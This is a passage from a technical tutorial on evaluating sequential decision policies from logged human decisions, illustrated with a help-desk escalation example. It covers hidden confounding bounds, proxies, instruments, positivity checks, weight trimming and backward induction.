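| Escalate everyone | 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.89 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.775 |
| Never escalate | 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.65 |

A factor of 4 is exactly right here because staff escalated 80% of severe tickets and 20% of mild ones. The bounds contain the true values but overlap too much to show which policy is better.

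A much weaker hidden factor is enough to make them overlap. With even odds of escalation, the extreme weights multiply or divide the odds of success by $\Lambda$. Those odds are $335/165 = 2.03$ with escalation and $400/100 = 4$ without, so the simple bounds meet when $2.03\Lambda = 4/\Lambda$, at $\Lambda = 1.40$. A hidden factor of that strength can move the probability of escalation only between 42% and 58%.

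The simple bounds are wider than they need to be because they don't fix the total of the weights. The escalated tickets stand in for all 1,000, so their true weights must add up to 1,000, but the weights used to calculate 0.34 add up to 1,244. Fixing the total at 1,000 gives the tighter bounds in the table, which meet at $\Lambda = 1.65$. For example, a hidden factor would have that strength if nobody could have solved 265 of the tickets, the other 735 would have ended well whatever staff did, and staff escalated 165 of the unsolvable tickets and 335 of the others. They would then have produced exactly this log, even though escalation made no difference.

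Whether 1.65 is a large influence depends on the help desk. One way to judge is to compare it with the influence of a recorded variable. If customers on an expensive plan have twice the odds of escalation, an unrecorded influence of 1.65 is easy to believe. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, recommend consulting experts, such as the doctors who make the decisions.

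The bounds must also allow for sampling error. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) does this by resampling the data many times and finding the highest and lowest estimates in each sample, which takes little computing. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the effect of eating fish on mercury in the blood.

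A cautious developer might choose the policy with the best worst case. In this log, that policy is never to escalate, which has a lower bound of 0.50 but is actually the worse of the two policies. From 2018 onwards, Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou developed a related method for finding a policy that does at least as well as a chosen baseline despite limited hidden confounding. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2022) note in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* that the baseline has to be a rule that uses only recorded information, so the policy isn't guaranteed to do as well as staff who could see severity.

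### When the hidden factor acts more than once

Small biases can compound over a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect. Half of all cases succeed, and a factor missing from the log determines which ones. At each step, the decision-maker takes action 1 with probability 59% if the case will succeed and 41% if it won't. With a single decision, action 1 seems to succeed 59% of the time and action 0 only 41%. Over ten decisions, cases that always received action 1 succeed 97% of the time and those that always received action 0 succeed 3% of the time, although the true rate is 50% for both.

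Namkoong and colleagues measure confounding with a factor $\Gamma$, which compares the odds of an action between two cases with the same history but different hidden values. (In the severity example, where the odds are 4 to 1 for severe tickets and 1 to 4 for mild ones, $\Gamma$ is 16 and $\Lambda$ is 4.) After $T$ decisions, the distortion can reach $\Gamma^{T/2}$, which is 32 in the present example, where $\Gamma$ is 2 and $T$ is 10. They conclude that when hidden factors can affect every decision, the results of off-policy evaluation are almost always open to question.

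They get useful bounds by assuming that only one decision, at a known step, had unrecorded reasons. In their main example, sepsis, an undiagnosed heart condition may affect whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, but they assume the team then follows protocols based on recorded measurements. For the confounded decision, patients who received the target policy's action keep their recorded outcomes. A regression fills in pessimistic outcomes for the others by penalising overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates. Ordinary importance weights account for the remaining decisions.

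The team tested this in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions per patient and a true $\Gamma$ of 5. Their bounds showed that starting antibiotics at once was better as long as the assumed $\Gamma$ was below 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides every case's weight by $\Gamma$, could support that conclusion only up to 1.75. In a simulation of language therapy for autistic children, standard evaluation ranked the worse of two policies higher when $\Gamma$ was 2, and the new bounds showed that confounding could explain the apparent advantage. The method has trouble beyond about ten decisions because too few cases match the target policy. It also can't solve the harder optimisation problem that comes from allowing even two to five confounded decisions.

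Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, limit how long a hidden factor lasts instead of how strong it is. They assume a new hidden factor arises at each step, which can affect that step's action and what happens next but has no direct effect after that. An acute flare of symptoms might fit this assumption, but chronic frailty would not.

The earlier two-decision log shows how much this matters. The target policy there asks a clarifying question and then escalates only after a bad turn, and its estimated value was 0.74. Suppose now that staff may have had unrecorded reasons for both decisions. The calculation starts from the last one:

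1. After the question and a bad turn, staff escalated 80% of tickets and solved half of those. Nobody knows how the other 20% would have fared with escalation, so the success rate could be anywhere from $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ to $0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60$.
2. After the question and no bad turn, staff left 75% of tickets unescalated and solved 80% of those, which gives a range of 0.60 to 0.85.
3. Staff asked the question on half of all tickets, and 20% of those took a bad turn. Among the other half, anywhere from none to all might have done so, which puts the overall chance of a bad turn between 0.10 and 0.60.
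4. The worst combination is $0.6 \times 0.40 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.48$, and the best is $0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.85 \approx 0.83$.

Alvarez and Ferrando prove that bounds of this kind are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. The bounds are wide, but computing them doesn't require guessing how strong the confounding is.

If the hidden factor persists, step 3 of the calculation is no longer valid. Tickets on which staff skipped the question might differ in some lasting way, such as the customer's patience, that also changes how well a later escalation would work. The first two ranges then don't apply to those tickets. Only the 380 tickets that followed the policy throughout provide direct evidence, and staff solved 280 of those. Under the policy, the other 620 could all have failed or all succeeded, so the range widens to between 0.28 and 0.90. In longer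 sequences, fewer tickets follow the policy to the end, and the range approaches 0 to 1.

Analysts can also limit both the strength and the duration of confounding. Alvarez and Ferrando describe earlier methods that assume confounders are fresh in each period and limited in strength, in which case step-by-step calculation still works. They also cite a 2025 extension of the marginal sensitivity model that allows lasting factors but requires a separate limit for every period. The analyst has to judge which assumption fits. A brief network fault is plausibly fresh, but a customer's technical skill will matter in every turn.

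### Proxies for the missing fact

Proximal inference needs two kinds of recorded variables, both of which reflect the hidden factor imperfectly. A treatment-side proxy may be related to the action but has no effect of its own on the outcome. An outcome-side proxy may be related to the outcome but is not affected by the action.

In the severity example, suppose customers mark 90% of severe tickets as urgent and 40% of mild ones. The mark may influence staff, but it doesn't change how hard the problem is to solve. The outcome-side proxy is the crash record that served earlier as a negative control (60% of severe tickets, 20% of mild ones). Severity itself is still missing, so the analyst sees only this:

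| Escalated | Marked urgent | Tickets | App had crashed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 56% | 63.5% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 36% | 81% |
| No | Yes | 250 | 34.4% | 72% |
| No | No | 250 | 21.6% | 88% |

Among escalated tickets, the crash rate and the success rate depend only on the share of severe tickets, and both are linear in that share. The success rate is therefore linear in the crash rate. The two groups of escalated tickets determine the line, which has slope $(63.5 - 81)/(56 - 36) = -0.875$. The app had crashed on 40% of all tickets, and at that rate the line gives a success rate of $81 - 0.875 \times 4 = 77.5\%$. The same steps for tickets that staff did not escalate give 65%. These are the true success rates for escalating every ticket and escalating none, and the analyst can calculate them without observing severity.

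The general method replaces the line with a bridge function, a function of the outcome-side proxy whose average reproduces the effect of the hidden factor on the outcome. Finding it requires proxies informative enough to reflect every relevant difference in the hidden factor, a condition called completeness. Two yes-or-no proxies, for instance, can't stand in for a factor with three levels. The proxies must also be valid. For example, the line is wrong if staff solve urgent tickets more often because they work harder on them.

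Estimates can be unstable even when the proxies are valid. The two groups that staff did not escalate have crash rates of 34.4% and 21.6%, and the analyst has to extend the line to 40%. If the urgent mark were only weakly related to severity, the two points would be close together, and small chance errors would change the line's slope a lot.

This problem gets worse with more decisions because each bridge function depends on the one estimated before it, so errors build up. *On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Gao, Bai and Cui, 2025) uses two types of bridge function, one built from each kind of proxy. For $K$ decisions, its estimator is consistent if any one of $K+1$ specified sets of bridge functions is correctly modelled. This extends double robustness, but it protects only against wrong models of the bridge functions, not against an invalid proxy.

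The running example is a study of the drug methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, with the number of tender joints as the outcome. The treatment-side proxy is a blood test that doctors often order before choosing a treatment. The outcome-side proxy is the patient's own rating of their condition, which doctors seldom use directly. Both choices rest on knowledge of how clinics work. If some doctors act on the patient's rating, it is no longer a valid outcome-side proxy.

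### Instruments and near-random assignment

An instrument is a variable that changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is unrelated to the hidden factor. In the airline-ticket example, Shao suggests fuel costs, which change the price of a ticket but not how much people want to fly.

At the help desk, the worker who happens to be free can serve as an instrument. In the earlier comparison of two workers with similar caseloads, the first worker's escalation rate was 20 percentage points higher than the second's, and the success rate was 2.5 percentage points higher. Dividing the difference in success by the difference in escalation gives $2.5/20 = 0.125$, or 12.5 percentage points per escalation, which is the true average effect.

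The answer is right because the two workers differed by 20 points on both severe and mild tickets. Suppose the second worker had instead escalated 30% of mild tickets and 70% of severe ones, while the first still escalated 30% and 90%. The workers would then differ by 10 points in escalation and 2 points in success, giving an estimated effect of 20 points, which is the effect on severe tickets only. An instrument reveals the effect on cases whose treatment depends on it, and extending the result to all cases requires further assumptions. The usual interpretation also requires that the worker who escalates more would escalate every ticket the other would.

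Bail decisions are a well-known use of this idea. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. The records also have a problem that researchers call selective labels, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return. A strict judge releases 80 of a comparable 100, and 16 fail to return. An algorithm then selects ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, including eight of the 18 who failed to return. That leaves 80 released defendants and ten failures, compared with the strict judge's 16, and every outcome in the comparison was observed. This tests the lenient judge and the algorithm in combination, since the algorithm never considered the ten people the judge had already jailed. It also doesn't test releasing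 more people than the lenient judge did.

Confounding is harder to remove from a sequence of decisions, because an instrument for the first decision can't remove it from the fifth. Alvarez and Ferrando cite methods that use a time-varying instrument, but even these may only narrow down which regime is best. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* shows how instruments and proxies from several logs can sometimes be combined when no single log has enough information. This requires the analyst to know which parts of the process are the same in all the logs.

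### Facts in the log that the agent will not have

Sometimes the log contains the confounder, but the new policy can't use it. The law may forbid the use of a protected characteristic, or the agent may have no access to the billing screen that staff could see. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for sequences of decisions.

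It is tempting to delete such a variable from the log, since the agent can't use it anyway. Doing so turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one. The solution is to use different information in the two halves of the importance weight:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\pi(A_k \mid \text{history available to the agent})}{\mu(A_k \mid \text{full recorded history})}.$$

Suppose the help desk did record severity, but the agent won't have access to it. To evaluate escalating everyone, the analyst gives each escalated severe ticket a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ and each escalated mild ticket a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$. The weighted successes are $240 \times 1.25 + 95 \times 5 = 775$ out of 1,000, which gives the correct success rate of 0.775. An analyst who deleted severity first would give every escalated ticket a weight of 2 and get 0.67. Similarly, the doubly robust estimator's outcome model needs to use the full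 log, while its target policy uses only what the agent will have.

The analyst can also use the log to estimate how much the missing variable would improve the policy. Kim and colleagues split the cases in two, learn one policy with all the variables and another with only the deployable ones from the first half, and compare their values on the second. In the earlier variant where escalation harms mild tickets, the best policy that uses severity escalates only severe tickets and achieves 0.75, while the best policy without it achieves 0.65. Finding a way to collect severity is therefore worth up to 10 points, before subtracting the cost of collecting it. In the original example, escalation helps every ticket, so knowing severity wouldn't improve the best policy, even though the analyst needs it to evaluate that policy.

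Kim and colleagues' confidence interval for this gap can fail when the two policies are identical. More fundamentally, the approach works only if the log contains every confounder.

### Using the human's choice as information

If staff act on something the log omits, their intended action is a clue to it. An agent could ask a worker "would you escalate this?" and use the answer as an input. Stensrud and colleagues call the best policy that uses both the recorded facts and the intended action superoptimal, because it is always at least as good as the best policy that uses the recorded facts alone. It is also at least as good as the worker, since always doing what the worker intends is one of the policies being compared.

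Suppose half of a company's tickets are about billing and half are technical. Billing tickets follow the original example, and technical tickets follow the variant in which escalation harms mild tickets. Staff escalate as before in both groups.

| Policy | Billing | Technical | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 0.735 | 0.71 | 0.7225 |
| Best policy using only recorded facts | 0.775 | 0.65 | 0.7125 |
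| Best policy that also uses the staff's intention | 0.775 | 0.71 | 0.7425 |

The third policy escalates every billing ticket and takes the worker's intended action on technical ones. It beats both the staff and the machine, even though it is not given each ticket's severity.

Finding this policy takes only three averages, the staff's present one and those from always taking each of the two actions. A worker should keep the intended action unless always taking the other one would give a better average than the staff's present one. For billing tickets, staff achieve 0.735 and always escalating achieves 0.775, so a worker who doesn't intend to escalate should do so. Never escalating achieves 0.65, so a worker who intends to escalate should go ahead. The rule works because "staff as usual" and "always escalate" treat the tickets that staff would escalate in the same way, so any difference between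 the two averages must come from the tickets that staff would leave alone.

The size of that difference follows from the same reasoning. With $a$ as the action that staff did not intend and $a'$ as the one they did,

$$E[Y(a) \mid A = a'] = \frac{E[Y(a)] - E[Y \mid A = a]\,P(A = a)}{P(A = a')}.$$

Escalating the billing tickets that staff would leave alone would raise the success rate on those tickets from 0.80 to $(0.775 - 0.67 \times 0.5)/0.5 = 0.88$.

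The log gives the staff's average directly, but a confounded log can't give the values of always and never escalating. Those have to come from a randomised trial in the same population, or from instruments or proxies. Stensrud and colleagues also describe a single trial that would provide all of these values. Doctors say whether they would send a patient to intensive care, and the patient is then randomly assigned to intensive care, to no intensive care, or to the doctor's preference. *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2025) extends the approach to cases where the effects can only be bounded.

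If there is no hidden confounding, the intended action adds no useful information, and the superoptimal policy is the same as the ordinary best one. A real improvement from using the intended action is evidence of a hidden confounder, and a reason to find out what information staff are using that the log omits.

Sometimes the best policy is to do the opposite of what the human intends. Stensrud and colleagues illustrate this with the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis. Doctors sent women to elite teaching wards when they expected complications, and Semmelweis noticed that these women died of fever more often. They were the most likely to need surgery, and the doctors who treated them came from autopsies with unwashed hands. The lasting remedy was handwashing rather than reversing every admission. Likewise, a rule that reverses staff decisions is a good reason to investigate why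 those decisions go wrong.

The guarantee depends on people forming their intentions as they did when the data were collected. A worker who knows that a rule will reverse their answer may start to answer differently, and then the rule no longer fits their answers. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking what the worker would have done before hearing of the study's results. The guarantee also holds only for the true superoptimal policy, so a policy estimated from limited data can do worse than the staff.

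In a long sequence of decisions, people have little reason to think hard about choices that an algorithm will make for them. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose initiation regimes, in which the human decides until it becomes better to switch to an algorithm, which then makes all the remaining decisions. The best time to switch can differ from case to case. Early on, a doctor may notice frailty or discomfort that nobody records. Later, test results and responses to treatment accumulate in the record, so the algorithm is at less of a disadvantage. The best initiation regime is at least as good on average as either the human or the algorithm alone.

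Combining a log of human decisions with an ordinary sequential trial is enough to learn such a regime when there is a single decision, but not when there are several. One suitable design leaves each case with the human until it is randomly moved into the trial, which can happen at any decision point. With two actions and two decisions, this design requires seven arms, compared with four in an ordinary sequential trial.

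A 1998 trial of anticoagulant dosing came close to using an initiation regime. Doctors chose the doses for 79% of patients in the computer-guided group during the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for clinicians to trust it. The computer-guided group's clotting measurements were closer to target than those of patients whose doctors chose every dose. The comparison does not show how much the handover contributed, because no group had computer-guided dosing from the first day.

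## Finding which actions the log can speak about

Even a log with no hidden confounders can't show the effect of an action that nobody took. The positivity assumption rules out such gaps, but of the 79 studies reviewed in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, 54 never mentioned it and only 20 reported checking it. The studies that used reinforcement learning left out their causal assumptions more often than those that used the g-formula and related methods.

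### Forbidden actions and rare actions

Some actions are missing from the log because a rule or a habit excludes them. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs, which current guidelines rule out for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Records of care under those guidelines can't show how well the drugs would work that late. At the help desk, staff must always escalate suspected fraud, so the log has no cases where they did something else. If a model always picks its most probable action, its log contains only that one action after each history.

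Other actions are missing from the log by chance. Suppose staff escalate 1% of tickets about an old product, and the log contains 40 such tickets. The chance that none of them was escalated is $0.99^{40} = 67\%$. In a log ten times as large, the chance falls to 1.8%. If a rule forbids escalating these tickets, the chance is 100% however large the log becomes.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call the two failures deterministic, when an action is forbidden, and stochastic, when it is merely rare. Enough data would determine the action's effect only in the stochastic case, and the sample at hand may be too small. The analyst can't tell from the counts alone which failure has occurred, and has to find out how people made the decisions. In their example, all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics took the action. If each of them had a 1% chance of not taking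 it, everyone would still take it in 86% of such samples.

In practice, doctors occasionally give penicillin by mistake to patients who are allergic to it, so the probability isn't strictly zero. Judging whether a handful of such mistakes can support a useful comparison requires knowledge of the field.

More data reliably fills gaps that arose by chance only when histories fall into a limited number of groups. If the history contains a continuous measurement or free text, almost every case is unique. The analyst then needs a model that estimates probabilities from similar cases, and must assume that the model is right. The results can depend heavily on which model is chosen. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, a logistic regression gives the missing action a positive probability. A random forest, which is more flexible, gives similar probabilities if each of its final groups must contain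 at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it can estimate the probability as zero, which leaves the importance weight undefined.

### How quickly matching sequences run out

Long sequences create gaps even when every single action is common. If the logging policy agrees with a deterministic target policy with probability $p$ at each of $K$ decisions, whatever happened before, then about $Np^K$ of $N$ logged sequences match throughout. With 10,000 sequences and 80% agreement:

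| Decisions | Matching sequences | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1,074 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 115 | 87 |
| 50 | 0.14 | about 70,000 |

An analyst would need about 7 million sequences to expect 100 matches after 50 decisions. To keep 1,000 of the 10,000 sequences, the two policies would have to agree on 95.5% of decisions.

Randomising the decisions guarantees positivity but doesn't remove this problem. *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (Kennedy, 2017) considers a trial that randomises ten yes-or-no treatments. The trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1% chance of missing at least one treatment sequence. With 20 treatments, it would need about 19 million.

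In real logs, the sequences that match the policy being evaluated also tend to be unusual. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a learned sepsis policy that chose among 25 treatments every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received every treatment it recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

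By one estimate in that study, the best policy was never to give fluids or blood-pressure drugs. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy were less ill to begin with. Weighting would normally correct for this by counting severely ill untreated patients more heavily, but the records contained almost none.

### Measuring the overlap

A first check is to plot the estimated propensities of the target policy's actions, $\hat\mu(\pi(H_k) \mid H_k)$, and look for values near zero. The next is to examine the importance weights $w_i$ of whole sequences. If the propensities are right and the support is complete, these weights average about 1. Their effective sample size is

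$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average with the same variance, if outcomes vary equally and independently of the weights. (Gottesman and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the number of cases with a nonzero weight.)

In the earlier two-decision log, 320 tickets match the policy "ask first and never escalate". The 20 with a bad turn have a weight of 10 each, and the other 300 have a weight of 2.67 each. The effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/(20 \times 10^2 + 300 \times 2.67^2) \approx 242$.

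Suppose staff had escalated 99 of the 100 tickets with the question and a bad turn, instead of 80. The one ticket they did not escalate would have a weight of 200, and the effective sample size would fall to 24. The estimate would be 0.84 if staff solved that ticket and 0.64 if they did not, while the policy's true value is 0.70.

If staff had escalated all 100, the log would contain nothing about a fifth of the cases. Yet the effective sample size would rise to 300, because every remaining weight would be equal, and the usual warning sign would disappear. The gap would still be visible in the total of the weights, which would be 800 instead of 1,000. Self-normalising would obscure it by dividing by 800, giving an estimate of 0.80.

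It therefore helps to measure directly how often the target policy leaves the log. Let $M(h)$ be the set of actions with enough logged cases after history $h$. Two useful quantities are

$$p_\pi = P_\pi\big(A_k \notin M(H_k)\text{ for some }k\big), \qquad u_\pi = \frac{E_\pi\big[\sum_k 1\{A_k \notin M(H_k)\}\big]}{E_\pi[K]}.$$

Here $p_\pi$ is the share of runs in which the policy takes at least one unsupported action, and $u_\pi$ is the share of its decisions that are unsupported. In the last example, $p_\pi$ is 20% and $u_\pi$ is 10%. When runs contain many decisions, $p_\pi$ can be large even if $u_\pi$ is small.

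Overlap can also be poor in short sequences. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied a stroke registry with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the 44,894 patients. The study's threshold for using importance weights was 48 times higher. Of the six treatments, the most common went to 59% of patients and the rarest to under 2%.

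These checks measure overlap, but they don't show how far a particular estimate may be off. To assess that, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, recommend a parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits models to the log, simulates new logs from them, and checks whether the estimator recovers the value that the fitted models imply. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, propose a diagnostic that shows, for each case, how well the data support an estimate for the chosen question. It is meant to help researchers find a similar question that the data support better, including when the treatment is a continuous dose.

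### What an interval can still settle

When the log lacks an action that a policy would take, an analyst can still report the range of values the policy could have. In the version of the log where staff escalated every ticket with the question and a bad turn, the log doesn't show how those tickets would turn out under "ask first and never escalate". The 80% of tickets without a bad turn are solved 80% of the time, which contributes $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ to the policy's success rate. The other 20% could all fail or all succeed, so the policy's value lies between 0.64 and 0.84. Escalation solves half of that 20%. If we assume that not escalating does no better, the upper limit falls to $0.64 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$.

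Skipping the question and escalating only after a bad turn has a value of 0.62, which is below even the wider range, so it must be worse. The narrower range depends on the assumption, which can fail. Suppose staff had instead *never* escalated after the question and a bad turn, and the analyst wanted to evaluate a policy that does. Assuming that escalation doesn't help would give a range of 0.64 to 0.70, which excludes the true value of 0.74.

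*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) applies this reasoning to ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that turns hospital records into a fixed simulator with 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Researchers use the simulator to compare policies. Only 2,238 of its 17,825 state-treatment pairs appeared more than 20 times in the records, so the simulator has to use invented outcomes for the other 15,587.

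By default, the software models an unsupported treatment as the average of the supported ones in the same state. It can instead assume that an unsupported treatment leads straight to death. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.780 under the averaging rule, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782, but only 0.008 under the death rule.

Alif and colleagues prove that the death rule gives a lower bound for any policy, whatever the unsupported treatments do, because no outcome is worse than death. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if those treatments have "no hidden benefit", meaning that taking one and then continuing with the policy is no better, on average, than taking the supported treatments that the rule averages over. Without that assumption, the upper bound is the lower bound plus $p_\pi$, since every run that leaves the log might have ended in survival.

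| Policy | Runs with an unsupported treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using supported treatments only | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, restricted to supported treatments | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatments | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

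The unrestricted version of BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method, ranks third of 19 policies under the averaging rule, but its interval doesn't place it above any of the others. The clinicians chose unsupported treatments in 12.1% of decisions, but nearly half of their runs include at least one. The clinicians' interval is wide because the benchmark leaves out what followed the treatments they rarely gave, even though the original records show how their patients fared.

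One policy certainly beats another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The team compared policies from 20 learning methods on 50 simulated datasets. Without assuming anything about the unsupported treatments, they could certify 53.5% of all comparisons, but almost all of these were between policies that chose only supported treatments. When at least one policy chose an unsupported treatment, the team could certify only 6.6% of comparisons.

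Assuming no hidden benefit raises that figure to 46.3%, but allowing even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit lowers it to 24.9%. For unrestricted BCQ, that tenth is only 0.4 percentage points of survival, and a ranking that depends on so small a difference reflects the rules for filling gaps.

To test the bounds, the team built similar benchmarks from simulators whose true behaviour they knew. On a sepsis simulator with exact transitions for the supported treatments, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. Of these, 110,330 needed no assumption and so could not have been wrong. The other 41,907 relied on the assumption and could have been wrong, but the assumption suited this simulator because rarely given treatments were mostly harmful there. On randomly generated problems where the team deliberately made rare actions better than they looked, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons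 that relied on the assumption were wrong.

The bounds also assume that the supported transitions are known, but a real benchmark has to estimate them from records. When the team estimated them from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, 10.6% of certified comparisons on the sepsis simulator were wrong, as were 9.2% on the random problems, which used 5,000 stays. Most of the errors on the sepsis simulator came from comparing two policies that both stayed within the supported treatments, so better rules for filling gaps couldn't have prevented them. In one setting, the error rate rose from 7.5% to 43.7% when the recorded state left out diabetes, which the simulated physician could see.

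In the settings where the team tried it, resampling the hospital stays to allow for estimation error reduced mistakes from 11.0% to 2.4%, but it also reduced the share of comparisons they could certify from 80.2% to 49.6%. Strict 95% confidence sets always contained the true values but were too wide to certify anything. An interval for missing actions therefore needs a separate allowance for sampling error, and with both included, we may be able to conclude little from the log.

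### Trimming weights and narrowing the question

Trimming caps the largest weights and often raises the smallest to a minimum. If the analyst caps the earlier ticket's weight of 200 at 10 and self-normalises, the estimate is 0.80 if staff solved that ticket and 0.79 if they did not. This estimate is stable, but it is nine or ten points above the true value because the ticket no longer has enough weight to represent all the tickets with a bad turn.

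*Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (Spreafico, 2025) measured this trade-off in simulated HIV treatment. Each dataset had 500 patients, about 90% of whom would certainly start treatment if a check-up showed a low immune-cell count. The table gives results over 1,000 datasets for the coefficient most directly related to treatment, whose true value was −1.5.

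| Limits on the weights | Average estimate | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Light trimming reduced the total error by a third. Heavier trimming gave the steadiest estimates but removed most of the treatment effect. An analyst with real data can't calculate the bias in this way, but can report the estimate at several trimming limits and see whether the conclusion changes.

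Restricting the population gives up some cases instead. The help desk's protocol excluded suspected fraud, so its result applies only to other tickets. The analyst must base exclusions on facts known when the clock starts, so can't drop tickets because they later went badly.

For gaps that arise later, the analyst can change the policy to make an exception wherever the log has no support, as Zivich and colleagues suggest. If staff always escalate when a bad turn follows the question, "ask first and never escalate" becomes "ask first and escalate only after a bad turn". The analyst can evaluate that rule from the log, and its value is 0.74. The analyst can't tell from the log whether the exception is a good idea, because it contains no such cases without escalation.

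### Asking about small changes

An analyst can also evaluate a policy that stays closer to the logged one. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes a common method, which softens a deterministic policy so that it takes the recommended action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and spreads the remaining $\varepsilon$ over the other actions. Every logged sequence whose actions all have positive probability under the softened policy then gets some weight.

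Suppose there are two actions at each decision and the logging policy takes the recommended one 80% of the time. If the target policy takes it with probability $q$, the average squared weight at each decision is $q^2/0.8 + (1-q)^2/0.2$. For 10,000 logged trajectories of $K$ decisions each, the effective sample size is approximately 10,000 divided by the $K$-th power of this average.

| Target policy takes the recommended action | 10 decisions | 20 decisions | 50 decisions |
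|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1,074 | 115 | under 1 |
| 99% | 1,307 | 171 | under 1 |
| 90% | 5,454 | 2,975 | 483 |
| 85.7% | 8,171 | 6,676 | 3,642 |

Softening the rule by 1% hardly helps. A 10% softening helps a lot, but over 50 decisions the softened policy follows the original rule throughout in only 0.5% of runs, so its value may be a poor guide to the value of the rule the developer wanted to evaluate.

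The last row is an example of what Kennedy calls an incremental intervention. It multiplies the odds of an action by a chosen factor $\delta$, so a logged probability of $\mu$ becomes

$$q = \frac{\delta\mu}{\delta\mu + 1 - \mu}.$$

With $\delta = 1.5$, a probability of 80% rises to 85.7%, 25% to 33%, and 5% to 7.3%. Probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change, so the method needs no positivity assumption. The weight of a single decision can't exceed 1.5, although the product of the weights can still grow over a long sequence. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues recommend these interventions in *Incremental causal effects* (2021), especially for repeated treatments, where positivity is more likely to fail.

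In the original two-decision log, raising the odds of both asking and escalating by half would increase the success rate from 66.4% to 68.2%. Kennedy describes such results as more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how outcomes would change if an action were somewhat more likely, but don't identify the best rule for taking it. Because the target depends on the logged propensities, no estimator of it can be doubly robust. This isn't a problem if the model recorded its own probabilities in the log, and a developer could carry out the intervention by shifting those probabilities.

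When an action varies in amount, a modified treatment policy changes the amount each case would otherwise have received. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (2024) points out that it is hard even to imagine an intervention that makes everyone exercise for 30 minutes. It is more realistic to ask what would happen if each person exercised five minutes longer.

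A help desk could similarly evaluate giving each customer a goodwill credit 10% larger than the one staff chose. This requires the log to contain slightly larger credits on similar tickets, whereas evaluating a $50 credit for everyone requires $50 credits even for trivial complaints. The log may still lack larger credits near the maximum, so the policy may have to leave the largest amounts unchanged. The policy also depends on staff continuing to choose the original amount, so its value doesn't show how well an agent that replaced them would do.

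## Learning a policy from the log

So far, the target policy was given, and the analyst only had to estimate its value. An analyst can also use the log to find a policy, but evaluating every candidate is rarely possible. For example, five recorded yes-or-no facts give 32 possible histories. With two actions to choose from after each history, there are $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, possible policies. Backward induction avoids this search by solving one decision at a time, starting with the last.

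### Working backwards from the last decision

Only the outcome follows the last decision, so the best action there is the one with the highest expected outcome given the history. Once the analyst knows that action, the decision before it becomes a single choice too:

$$Q_2(h_2,a)=E[Y\mid H_2=h_2,A_2=a],\qquad V_2(h_2)=\max_a Q_2(h_2,a),$$
$$Q_1(h_1,a)=E[V_2(H_2)\mid H_1=h_1,A_1=a].$$

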